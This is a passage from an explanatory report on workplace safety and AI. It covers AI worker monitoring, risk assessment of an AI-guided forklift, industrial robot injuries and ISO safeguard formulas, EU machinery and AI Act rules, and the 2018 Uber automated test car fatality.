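The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but a large sample doesn't correct a biased comparison. Castiblanque and Pizzi adjusted for sociodemographic characteristics, but a delivery driver and a bookkeeper of the same age, sex and education face very different dangers, and the driver is probably more likely to work under a tracking system. Employers may also install monitoring because they have had accidents. The survey took place at one point in time, so its data can't distinguish these explanations from the one the researchers prefer, that the AI "digital supervisor" itself increases the likelihood of harm.

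Their explanation is still reasonable. They report that this kind of monitoring is most strongly associated with reduced autonomy (odds ratio 2.2), followed by time pressure and stress, depression or anxiety (both 1.5). This is the combination of high demands and low control that Karasek's model predicts, and hurried workers with little say over their pace could plausibly have more accidents. To test this, researchers would need injury records from the same sites before and after they installed the software, and from similar sites that never installed it. Warehouses would be a good place to look because software often sets the pace there.

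So an employer can't use either statistic to judge how dangerous a particular AI system is. But the survey is a good reason to ask about pace and control when assessing a system that monitors people, even if its purpose is safety.

### Starting from the system or from the worker

Employers have to turn a list of hazards into something they can check. Steimers and Schneider sort risks by the properties of the AI system that cause them. Their categories include fairness, privacy, the degree of automation and control, the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency, security, hardware and the maturity of the technology. This suits engineers, who can address most of these properties. If a camera system performs poorly because its surroundings are too varied, an engineer can simplify the surroundings. If nobody can follow the system's decisions, a simpler model may help, though Steimers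 and Schneider caution that simpler models are often less accurate.

In *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2022) describe a scorecard for workplace AI risks that they developed with the Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales, Australia. They divided the adoption of an AI system into steps, from deciding what it should predict, through choosing the training data, to using feedback from its results. They then made a grid of these steps and Australia's eight national AI ethics principles, and listed in each cell ways that workers could be harmed. Finally, they linked the entries to the physical, biomechanical, cognitive and psychological demands that Australian safety professionals already assess.

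In one of the review's examples, a firm uses a system to predict when workers are becoming exhausted but has no plan for preventing exhaustion. The predictions could be accurate, secure and easy to explain, so an engineer checking the system's properties might find nothing to fix, because the harm comes from what the employer does with the output. In another example, a workflow system keeps giving the hardest tasks to the same few people while colleagues in the same role avoid those tasks.

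The scorecard covers some technical faults too, such as training data that don't represent the workplace, but a line manager filling it in would need an engineer to check for them. It also starts early, so an employer who asks about workload before buying a system can still choose a different one. Cebulla and colleagues cite David Collingridge's observation that a technology's side effects are hardest to see at the beginning, when the technology is easy to change, and become obvious once changing it is difficult.

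The evidence behind the scorecard is mostly expert opinion. It comes from 30 initial interviews, 26 with AI experts and only four with health and safety specialists, followed by workshops and more interviews. The scorecard does address a risk that few businesses recognised. In a 2020 McKinsey survey cited in the scorecard paper, 19 percent of businesses recognised physical safety as a risk of AI and 15 percent were addressing it, compared with 62 and 51 percent for cybersecurity.

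### A forklift in shared aisles

Suppose the warehouse replaces one of its driverless trucks with an AI-guided forklift. The forklift uses cameras and a learned model to find pallets and recognise people, and it shares the aisles with workers on foot. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and a real assessment would have to use measured values.

Steimers and Schneider begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. It is sensible to decide this before calculating the actual risk, and the decision requires no knowledge of AI. The factors they list include the benefit, the cost and whether people take the risk voluntarily. The people on foot did not choose to share an aisle with the forklift, which is a reason to set a strict limit.

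**Hazards.** The forklift can hit someone, crush them against a rack, tip over or drop a load. Any safety officer who knows ordinary forklifts can list these hazards. The AI's failures are harder to list, and this is the first point where the assessment depends on someone understanding the system. The model may miss a person crouching at a low shelf, misjudge a distance, or make the forklift brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there and drop its load. The NIOSH categories add cyberattacks and loss of skill. The scorecard prompts the assessor to ask about workload, because people who must keep up with the forklift may start taking shortcuts across its path.

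**Who is exposed.** Order pickers are the obvious group, but cleaners on the night shift, temporary staff in December, visiting lorry drivers and the technician who repairs the forklift are easier to overlook. A safety officer can find most of these people by watching the aisles for a few weeks, without knowing anything about the model. Judging whether the forklift recognises all of them equally well requires someone who knows the training data. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, warn that AI trained on unrepresentative data can work worse for some groups of workers, and found little research on how the design of such tools affects their results. For instance, if the training images contained no wheelchair users, a good average detection rate could hide a serious danger to an employee who uses a wheelchair.

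The assessor can estimate **severity** with ordinary physics, without understanding the AI. A loaded forklift weighing 4 tonnes and moving at 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, carries 8 kilojoules of energy. At half the speed it carries a quarter as much. But a forklift that pins someone against a steel rack can kill even at low speed, so the assessor should assume that the worst outcome is death.

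**Probability.** An assessor can multiply the three parts of workplace risk from Steimers and Schneider. Suppose people step into the forklift's path 200 times a day, 250 days a year, or 50,000 times a year. If the model misses one person in 10,000, it will miss five a year. If the person fails to jump clear in one of every ten misses, the forklift will hit someone about once every two years.

This step requires the most understanding of the system, because its result depends heavily on the miss rate. Injury records for other robots can suggest what kinds of accident to expect, but the manufacturer needs testing to estimate the miss rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000, it would need roughly 30,000 test encounters without a miss, under conditions that match the warehouse. Someone then has to judge whether the test conditions match. The manufacturer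 can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

The multiplication also treats the three factors as independent, which they may not be. A worker who has seen the forklift stop a thousand times may no longer look up when it approaches. As the model improves, people may get worse at avoiding the forklift, so a tenfold better detector could reduce injuries by less than tenfold.

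**Controls.** In the order of the hierarchy, the employer's options look like this:

| Level | Measure | What someone must understand about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Run the forklift only when nobody is on the floor | Nothing |
| Substitution | Use a vehicle whose motor can't exceed 1 metre per second | Nothing |
| Engineering | Fence off the forklift's lane, with gates that cut its power when they open | Nothing |
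| Engineering | Add a conventional laser scanner that stops the forklift for any object | Nothing, but someone must know the stopping distance |
| Engineering | Rely on the learned model to recognise people | The conditions in which it misses them |
| Administrative | Have a remote supervisor watch and press stop | What the forklift is doing and will do next, within a second or two |
| Administrative | Mark walking routes and train workers | Enough to tell workers when not to trust it |
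| Protective equipment | Issue reflective vests | Whether the model recognises people who wear them |

Most of the measures near the top of the hierarchy work whether or not anyone understands the model, which is another reason to use the hierarchy when the machine contains AI. Reflective vests sometimes stopped automatic braking from working in the night tests on cars, so an employer who issues them without testing them on this forklift could be adding to the risk.

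A lower speed shortens the stopping distance, which is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the forklift needs 1.9 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and 0.6 metres from half that speed. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the distances rise to 3.3 metres and 1 metre, so the forklift can stop for someone who steps out two metres ahead only at the lower speed. If a remote supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, the forklift needs 4.3 metres to stop from the higher speed, even on a dry floor.

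The fence reduces the risk of collision more than any of the other engineering measures. If it prevents 95 percent of encounters, 2,500 remain, and the expected number of collisions falls from one every two years to one every 40 years. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* (Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues, 2025) reviews a more flexible alternative: wearable devices that track where workers are and can warn of a danger nearby. Such a device could help protect someone hidden behind a rack, where no camera can see them. It would not protect the visiting lorry driver who never received one, and it would introduce the monitoring that the NIOSH table lists as a hazard in its own right. Huber and colleagues found that research on AI safety systems covers some of the systems' own risks much less than others.

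Steimers and Schneider also require checking for risks that the controls themselves create. A forklift at half speed moves fewer pallets, so the warehouse may buy another forklift, and encounters rise again. Workers in a hurry may prop open a gate or disable the switch that cuts the power. The safety officer can spot these problems by asking the workers, who usually know which rules keep them from doing the job.

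**Reassessment.** An ordinary forklift changes mainly through wear, but a software update can change this one overnight. The new version may recognise pallets better but people worse. If an update raised the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in 3,000, expected collisions would rise from one every two years to nearly two a year without the fence, and from one every 40 years to one every 12 years with it.

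The employer probably doesn't understand the system well enough to tell whether an update affects how it recognises people, and perhaps the manufacturer doesn't either. The employer can avoid the question by assuming that every update does, and running the forklift at low speed until it passes a fixed set of tests. The tests use dummies standing, crouching and wearing the warehouse's own vests, in the darkest aisle and on a wet floor. A small set of tests won't reveal a change from one miss in 10,000 to one in 3,000, but it can catch a large failure, such as a model that no longer recognises the vests.

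Other triggers need no technical judgement: a replaced camera, a new speed setting, different workwear, a changed layout, the arrival of seasonal staff, or any near miss. Slow deterioration is harder to catch, because most near misses end with someone stepping aside and thinking no more of it. Steimers and Schneider borrow a remedy from medical devices, whose makers must monitor their products after sale and correct them in the field if necessary. One fenced warehouse would go decades without a collision, but a manufacturer with a thousand such forklifts in use could expect to hear of 25 a year if its customers report them.

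## Industrial robots: injuries faster than a supervisor can act

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He was in his forties, worked for a robotics company and had come to check whether the robot's sensor was working. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

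Early reports said the robot had mistaken a worker for a box. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* attributed this to the police, and The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried a similar version from the Yonhap news agency. On 9 November the police gave a different account. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, said the robot was only a machine that put boxes on pallets, not an advanced AI robot. A second official said security footage showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it.

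At that point the police were still checking for defects, poor design and human error, but nothing in their later account points to machine learning. Like a supervisor, the man had to judge that evening whether the machine was working properly, and he probably understood it better than most people in the plant. If the second account is right, he was holding a box, so a more accurate box sensor would not have saved him, but cutting the power to the arm's motors while leaving the sensor on would have.

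### Who gets hurt, and when

The best count of deaths comes from NIOSH. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Only seven of the 41 involved mobile robots. In 32 of the 41, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

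At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records give the type of maintenance for 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance is recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Some of this rise may come from better records, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

Maintenance is dangerous because it takes people past the fence. In the first robot-related death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting it down, and the arm struck him. In a later case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Layne recommends shutting off all power and putting a physical lock on the switch, known as lockout, so that nobody can turn the machine back on while someone is inside.

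Injuries are much more common than deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe-injury reports that American employers file with the federal safety regulator, OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke legs and feet.

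The largest data set is more recent and comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims. About 85 percent were for injuries that kept the worker away for a week or less, while six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half of all costs. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period. The researchers think better safety standards may have contributed, but they had no reliable employee counts and could not calculate injury rates. If the workforce at the insured factories shrank, that would also have reduced claims.

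The Ohio claims include many injuries that were not caused by a moving arm. Reviewers could tell whether the robot had power in 724 claims, and in 202 of those (28 percent) it did not. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading workpieces, accounted for a fifth of all claims. Reviewers also classed three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but this probably means any work shared with a robot, because arms designed to work next to people were rare in the early years of the study.

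This evidence doesn't show how often AI injures anyone. Layne coded the robot's type, whether it was mobile and whether someone was maintaining it. Suresh and colleagues coded mobility, collaboration, cages and power. Neither study recorded whether the robot's software had learned its behaviour from data, and the one-to-three-sentence descriptions in the Ohio claims would rarely have revealed it. In more than half of those claims, reviewers couldn't even tell whether the robot was in a cage. Layne thought most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, but the study's data end in 2017, so it can't rule out a problem with newer machines. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that a standard classification for robot injuries would make cases easier to find. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, but if the software was trained on data,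 investigators would also need its version.

Robots probably make factories safer overall. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research linking robot adoption to fewer injuries in the United States and Germany, fewer fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy, and fewer compensation claims per worker in South Korea. These findings make sense if robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, but workers still have to enter the robots' work areas to clear jams.

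### How far a person walks before the machine stops

Engineers decide how far a light curtain or scanner must be from a machine with a formula from ISO 13855, an international standard on the placing of safeguards. In its basic form it is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance between the point where the safeguard detects someone and the dangerous part of the machine. *K* is the person's approach speed, for which the standard uses 1.6 metres per second when walking. *T* is the total time from detection until the dangerous movement has stopped, including sensor and controller delays and braking. *C* allows for how far a person can intrude before the safeguard reacts, for example by reaching over or through it. With a scanner near the floor, an outstretched arm can add about a metre.

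If an automatic system takes 0.5 seconds in total to stop the machine, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time, so the safeguard has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. If a supervisor replaces the sensor and takes 2 seconds to notice the person and press stop, the person covers 3.2 metres before the machine starts to brake. If braking takes another 0.3 seconds, the total is 3.7 metres, again before the allowance. Few factories have that much empty floor around every robot, and the calculation assumes that the supervisor is looking at the right place.

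A technician inside the cell may be 50 centimetres from the robot's arm. An arm moving at 2 metres per second covers that distance in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person needs to react to a simple signal they are expecting. Nobody outside the cell can recognise the danger and press a button in that time, however well they understand the robot.

A stop button works much better when the machine is slow. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets a reduced-speed manual mode for when someone has to work close to a powered robot, and limits its speed to 0.25 metres per second. At that speed the arm takes 2 seconds to move half a metre, so the technician has some chance to step back. The technician also holds a switch that allows movement only in its middle position, so the robot stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

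A stop button can also limit the harm after an impact. When a robot first killed a man in the United States, in 1979, it kept working after it struck him, and nobody found him for half an hour. Someone who could see the cell and reach a stop button could have stopped the robot and called for help. But an industrial robot's brakes normally lock when the power goes off, so a stop can leave a person pinned. Staff need to know how to release the brakes or move the arm by hand.

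The supervisor's button is therefore useful for dangers that develop over several seconds, such as a pallet starting to lean, and for keeping an accident from getting worse, but it can't be the main protection against being hit. Unlike a stop command, a lock on the power switch also protects the technician from a colleague who sees a stopped machine and restarts it.

### Limits on speed, distance and force

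ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot itself and one for the complete installation, including tools, fences and workpieces. The new edition, published in February 2025, incorporates rules for people and robots sharing a space, which were previously in a separate 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade.

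Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stay far enough from people to stop before it touches them. Sensors measure the distance, and the controller slows or stops the arm when someone gets too close. The formula for the minimum distance resembles the one in ISO 13855 but adds the robot's own movement. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. In that time, the person walks 0.64 metres towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. The minimum separation is therefore 0.89 metres, plus allowances for intrusion and measurement error. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes with the same force, the 0.89 metres falls to 0.49.

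Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a worker, but keeps the contact mild enough to avoid injury. The 2016 specification set separate limits for different parts of the body. For a steady squeeze, it allowed 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. It allowed twice the force for a brief impact on the hand, but had no such allowance for the face.

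Limits on pressure are needed as well as limits on force. A force of 140 newtons produces 35 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 4 square centimetres, but 1,400 through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German Aerospace Center tests of a lightweight arm with sharp tools on materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Researchers are still working out some of the thresholds. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) covers shearing contact with hands and fingers, using pig tissue as a substitute for human tissue. This is useful because many of the severe injuries are finger amputations.

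Safeguards are easier to plan when a robot repeats a programmed path. The installer can find the fastest point, measure the stopping time with the heaviest load and place the safeguards to match. A robot that uses a learned model to choose its own movements may take a path that nobody has tested, so the installer has to assume full speed and full reach in any direction. A separate conventional controller can cap the speed and keep the arm out of certain areas, whatever the model commands, though the robot will probably need more room or work more slowly.

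Manufacturers may want to win back that space by predicting what people will do. *Survey on embodied AI for industry* lists predicting workers' movements accurately among the requirements for robots in shared areas, along with slowing down, replanning and emergency stops. Prediction can help a robot avoid unnecessary stops, but the distance formulas assume that the person walks straight towards the machine. If the robot keeps its speed because a model predicts that the person will turn left, a wrong prediction uses up the safety margin. A manufacturer that relies on such predictions has to prove that the model is reliable enough for a safety function.

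A robot that uses machine learning may also choose what it picks up. Suppose an installer sets the force limits for a rounded gripper, and the robot then picks up a box cutter while clearing a table. The arm stays within those limits, but they no longer protect anyone's hand. The installer would have to restrict which objects the robot may grip, as with Steimers and Schneider's fixed set of workpieces.

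Cutting the power to a fenced arm normally locks it in place, but a standing humanoid may fall over because it has to keep moving to stay upright. If a humanoid toppled from standing like a stiff, uniform rod 1.7 metres tall, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could hit anyone within 1.7 metres. A real humanoid would crumple and fall differently, but a 70-kilogram robot would still lose several hundred joules on the way down, far more energy than in the gentle contact that force limiting is meant to ensure.

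A balancing robot can remain dangerous after someone presses its emergency stop, because the stop might have to make it crouch or sit down first, which takes time and depends on working motors and balance software. ISO has started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance. Until engineers have a proven way to bring a humanoid safely to the ground, an employer can keep people out of the area where it could fall as well as the area it can reach.

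### The Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, the binding rules for new machines will come from the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a directive from 2006. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), the regulation will take effect on 20 January 2027 with no transition period.

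Under the regulation, manufacturers of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must use one of the stricter assessment procedures if the component ensures a safety function. These procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products. The same rule applies to a learned safety system built into a machine. A sensor that learns to recognise people and stops the robot could therefore need outside assessment. Software that only finds the quickest way to stack boxes would not fall under this rule if its failure could not endanger anyone.

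The regulation also restricts self-evolving control systems. They must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The first requirement is especially useful because an inspector can test it without knowing how the model makes its decisions.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A model that keeps learning in the factory obviously qualifies, but many manufacturers train a model once and then freeze it, so its behaviour came from training but no longer evolves after sale. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European machinery associations considered the meaning unsettled. In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked for the AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months.

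The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. The associations dropped the request on AI from the new version they published in March 2026, without giving a reason. For safety, it makes sense to assess frozen models just as strictly, because they are easier to test but can still fail to recognise a worker.

### The move to Section B

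Machines with AI safety functions also fall under the EU AI Act, whose Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as the product law, while almost none of those requirements apply directly to products under Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

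The requirements are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

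Industry's main argument is that two laws covering the same component create duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational risk body, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine. There is also a safety argument for a single assessment, because the danger depends on how the component and the machine work together. For example, a person detector that reacts in 0.2 seconds may be fast enough for a slow conveyor but too slow for a fast robot arm.

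VDMA, the German engineering association that represents machine builders, supported the plan as a way to reduce bureaucracy, but complained during the negotiations that lawmakers were adding complicated provisions. It preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers couldn't agree on a real simplification.

Trade unions opposed the move. industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, called the move more than a technical adjustment. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, it asked for a binding guarantee that worker protection would not decline. It also asked whether the Commission had assessed the effect on workers' safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that strict requirements are necessary, not an administrative burden, because AI is taking over functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used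 to perform.

The final law partly meets the unions' request. The Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but it has to carry over only the Act's "relevant" requirements. EUROGIP concludes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The timing is a separate problem because the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, about 18 months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. The same amending law also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so the move to Section B did not create this gap by itself. KAN (2026), a German commission on safety standards in which employers, unions, the state and accident insurers are represented, criticised the long postponement while the law was still a proposal. It saw no need for a delay in sectors that already had product rules and, in keeping with the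 hierarchy of controls, wanted AI systems to be safe by design.

In the meantime, manufacturers will still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements and have self-evolving safety components assessed by an outside body. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

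The list of AI Act rules that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers, in this case employers, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After the move, Article 26 no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in a machine. The Machinery Regulation is mainly addressed to manufacturers, so it is not an obvious place for such a duty, and KAN insists that product rules and workplace rules should remain separate. Employers must still assess risks and train workers under general OSH law. But if a factory installs a robot designed for human oversight, no AI-specific rule requires the employer to check that the person overseeing it can do so competently.

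## The Uber test driver: watching an automated vehicle for hours

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber, which was developing software to replace human drivers. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and the car and take over if the software made a mistake. Unlike a technician half a metre from a robot arm, who has no time to react, Vasquez had a brake pedal and several seconds in which Herzberg was in plain view.

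The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lights.

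| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
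| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
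| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted where an object was going partly from where it had been. But each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object with no past movement. It also didn't account for pedestrians who might want to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because its operators practised for it with motorised dummies on a closed course.

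Uber deliberately programmed the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", for situations where avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above 0.71 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no signal that the second had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

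Judging from the recorded speeds, the car would probably have hit Herzberg much more slowly, if at all, without the delay. It had about 22 metres left when the delay began, and stopping in that distance takes about 0.85 g if the brakes act instantly. Police tests found that the SUV could average 0.92 g on that road, but real brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her. Even at Uber's own limit of 0.71 g, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17.

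The SUV also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber had therefore switched off an engineering control that might well have saved Herzberg, and was relying on the operator instead.

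### What Vasquez failed to do, and what she could not have known

A television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous loop. She told investigators that she had been using the event-logging tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no input. Her defence later argued that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages.

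The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction could not have stopped it in time.

The tablet showed Vasquez the route and the car's movement, but not that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead, or that the car had detected an emergency and depended on her to act. She didn't need this information to see the woman in the road. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

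But an operator who sees a pedestrian still has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to step in when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. A careful operator in a car that usually slows down smoothly therefore has a reason to wait, and waiting uses up some of those 2 to 4 seconds.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a very reliable automated car that eventually failed to avoid an object in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. So even if Uber had enforced its phone ban perfectly, some of its operators might still have reacted too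 late.

### The job

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Then Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to log something, and there was no second person to watch it. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

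The route was an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop. Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators had to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and could do this for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. In Karasek's terms this is a passive job, with little to do or decide.

Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but line managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

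Even with these few checks, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number was probably higher because Uber checked so rarely. Before the crash, the company had good evidence that some of its operators were not watching the road, and it had recently removed the person most likely to notice.

### Why watching gets harder

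During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in their watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second, 27 percent in the third and 28 percent in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline happened within the first hour, so a break every four and a half hours comes too late to prevent it.

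In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful, although an employer might assume it is restful because the car drives itself. This stress matters for their health as well as for safety.

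Drivers' habits also change over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and researchers at MIT lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. By the end of the month, those whose cars could steer within the lane and keep their distance were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using their phones or taking both hands off the wheel.

People get worse at catching a machine's failures when it performs steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 with a flight simulation in which participants did other tasks while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

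This is a fairly sensible way to use attention, which makes it hard to train away. Suppose a car needs an operator to intervene once every 100 miles. An operator on Uber's loop would see a failure about every nine laps and would have good reason to keep watching. If engineers improve the car until it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, an operator who has done 73 laps has only about an 8 percent chance of having seen a failure, so experience gives them little reason to keep watching. Bainbridge's warning about leaving people to monitor automation applies most strongly to automation that is good but not good enough to run unsupervised.

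The habits that people develop over weeks with a dependable machine are a better explanation for what Vasquez did than the vigilance decrement alone. The show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she can't have turned to it because her attention had worn out during that trip. More frequent breaks would help with tired attention, but probably not with an operator who no longer expects anything to happen.

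### How long a takeover takes

Many designs try to solve the problem by letting the person relax until the car asks for help. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and longer if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Stable steering took longer to return, 35 to 40 seconds in a 2014 study by Merat and colleagues.

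About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software warned Vasquez that it was switching itself off, and she took control 3 seconds later. The alert before the collision came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

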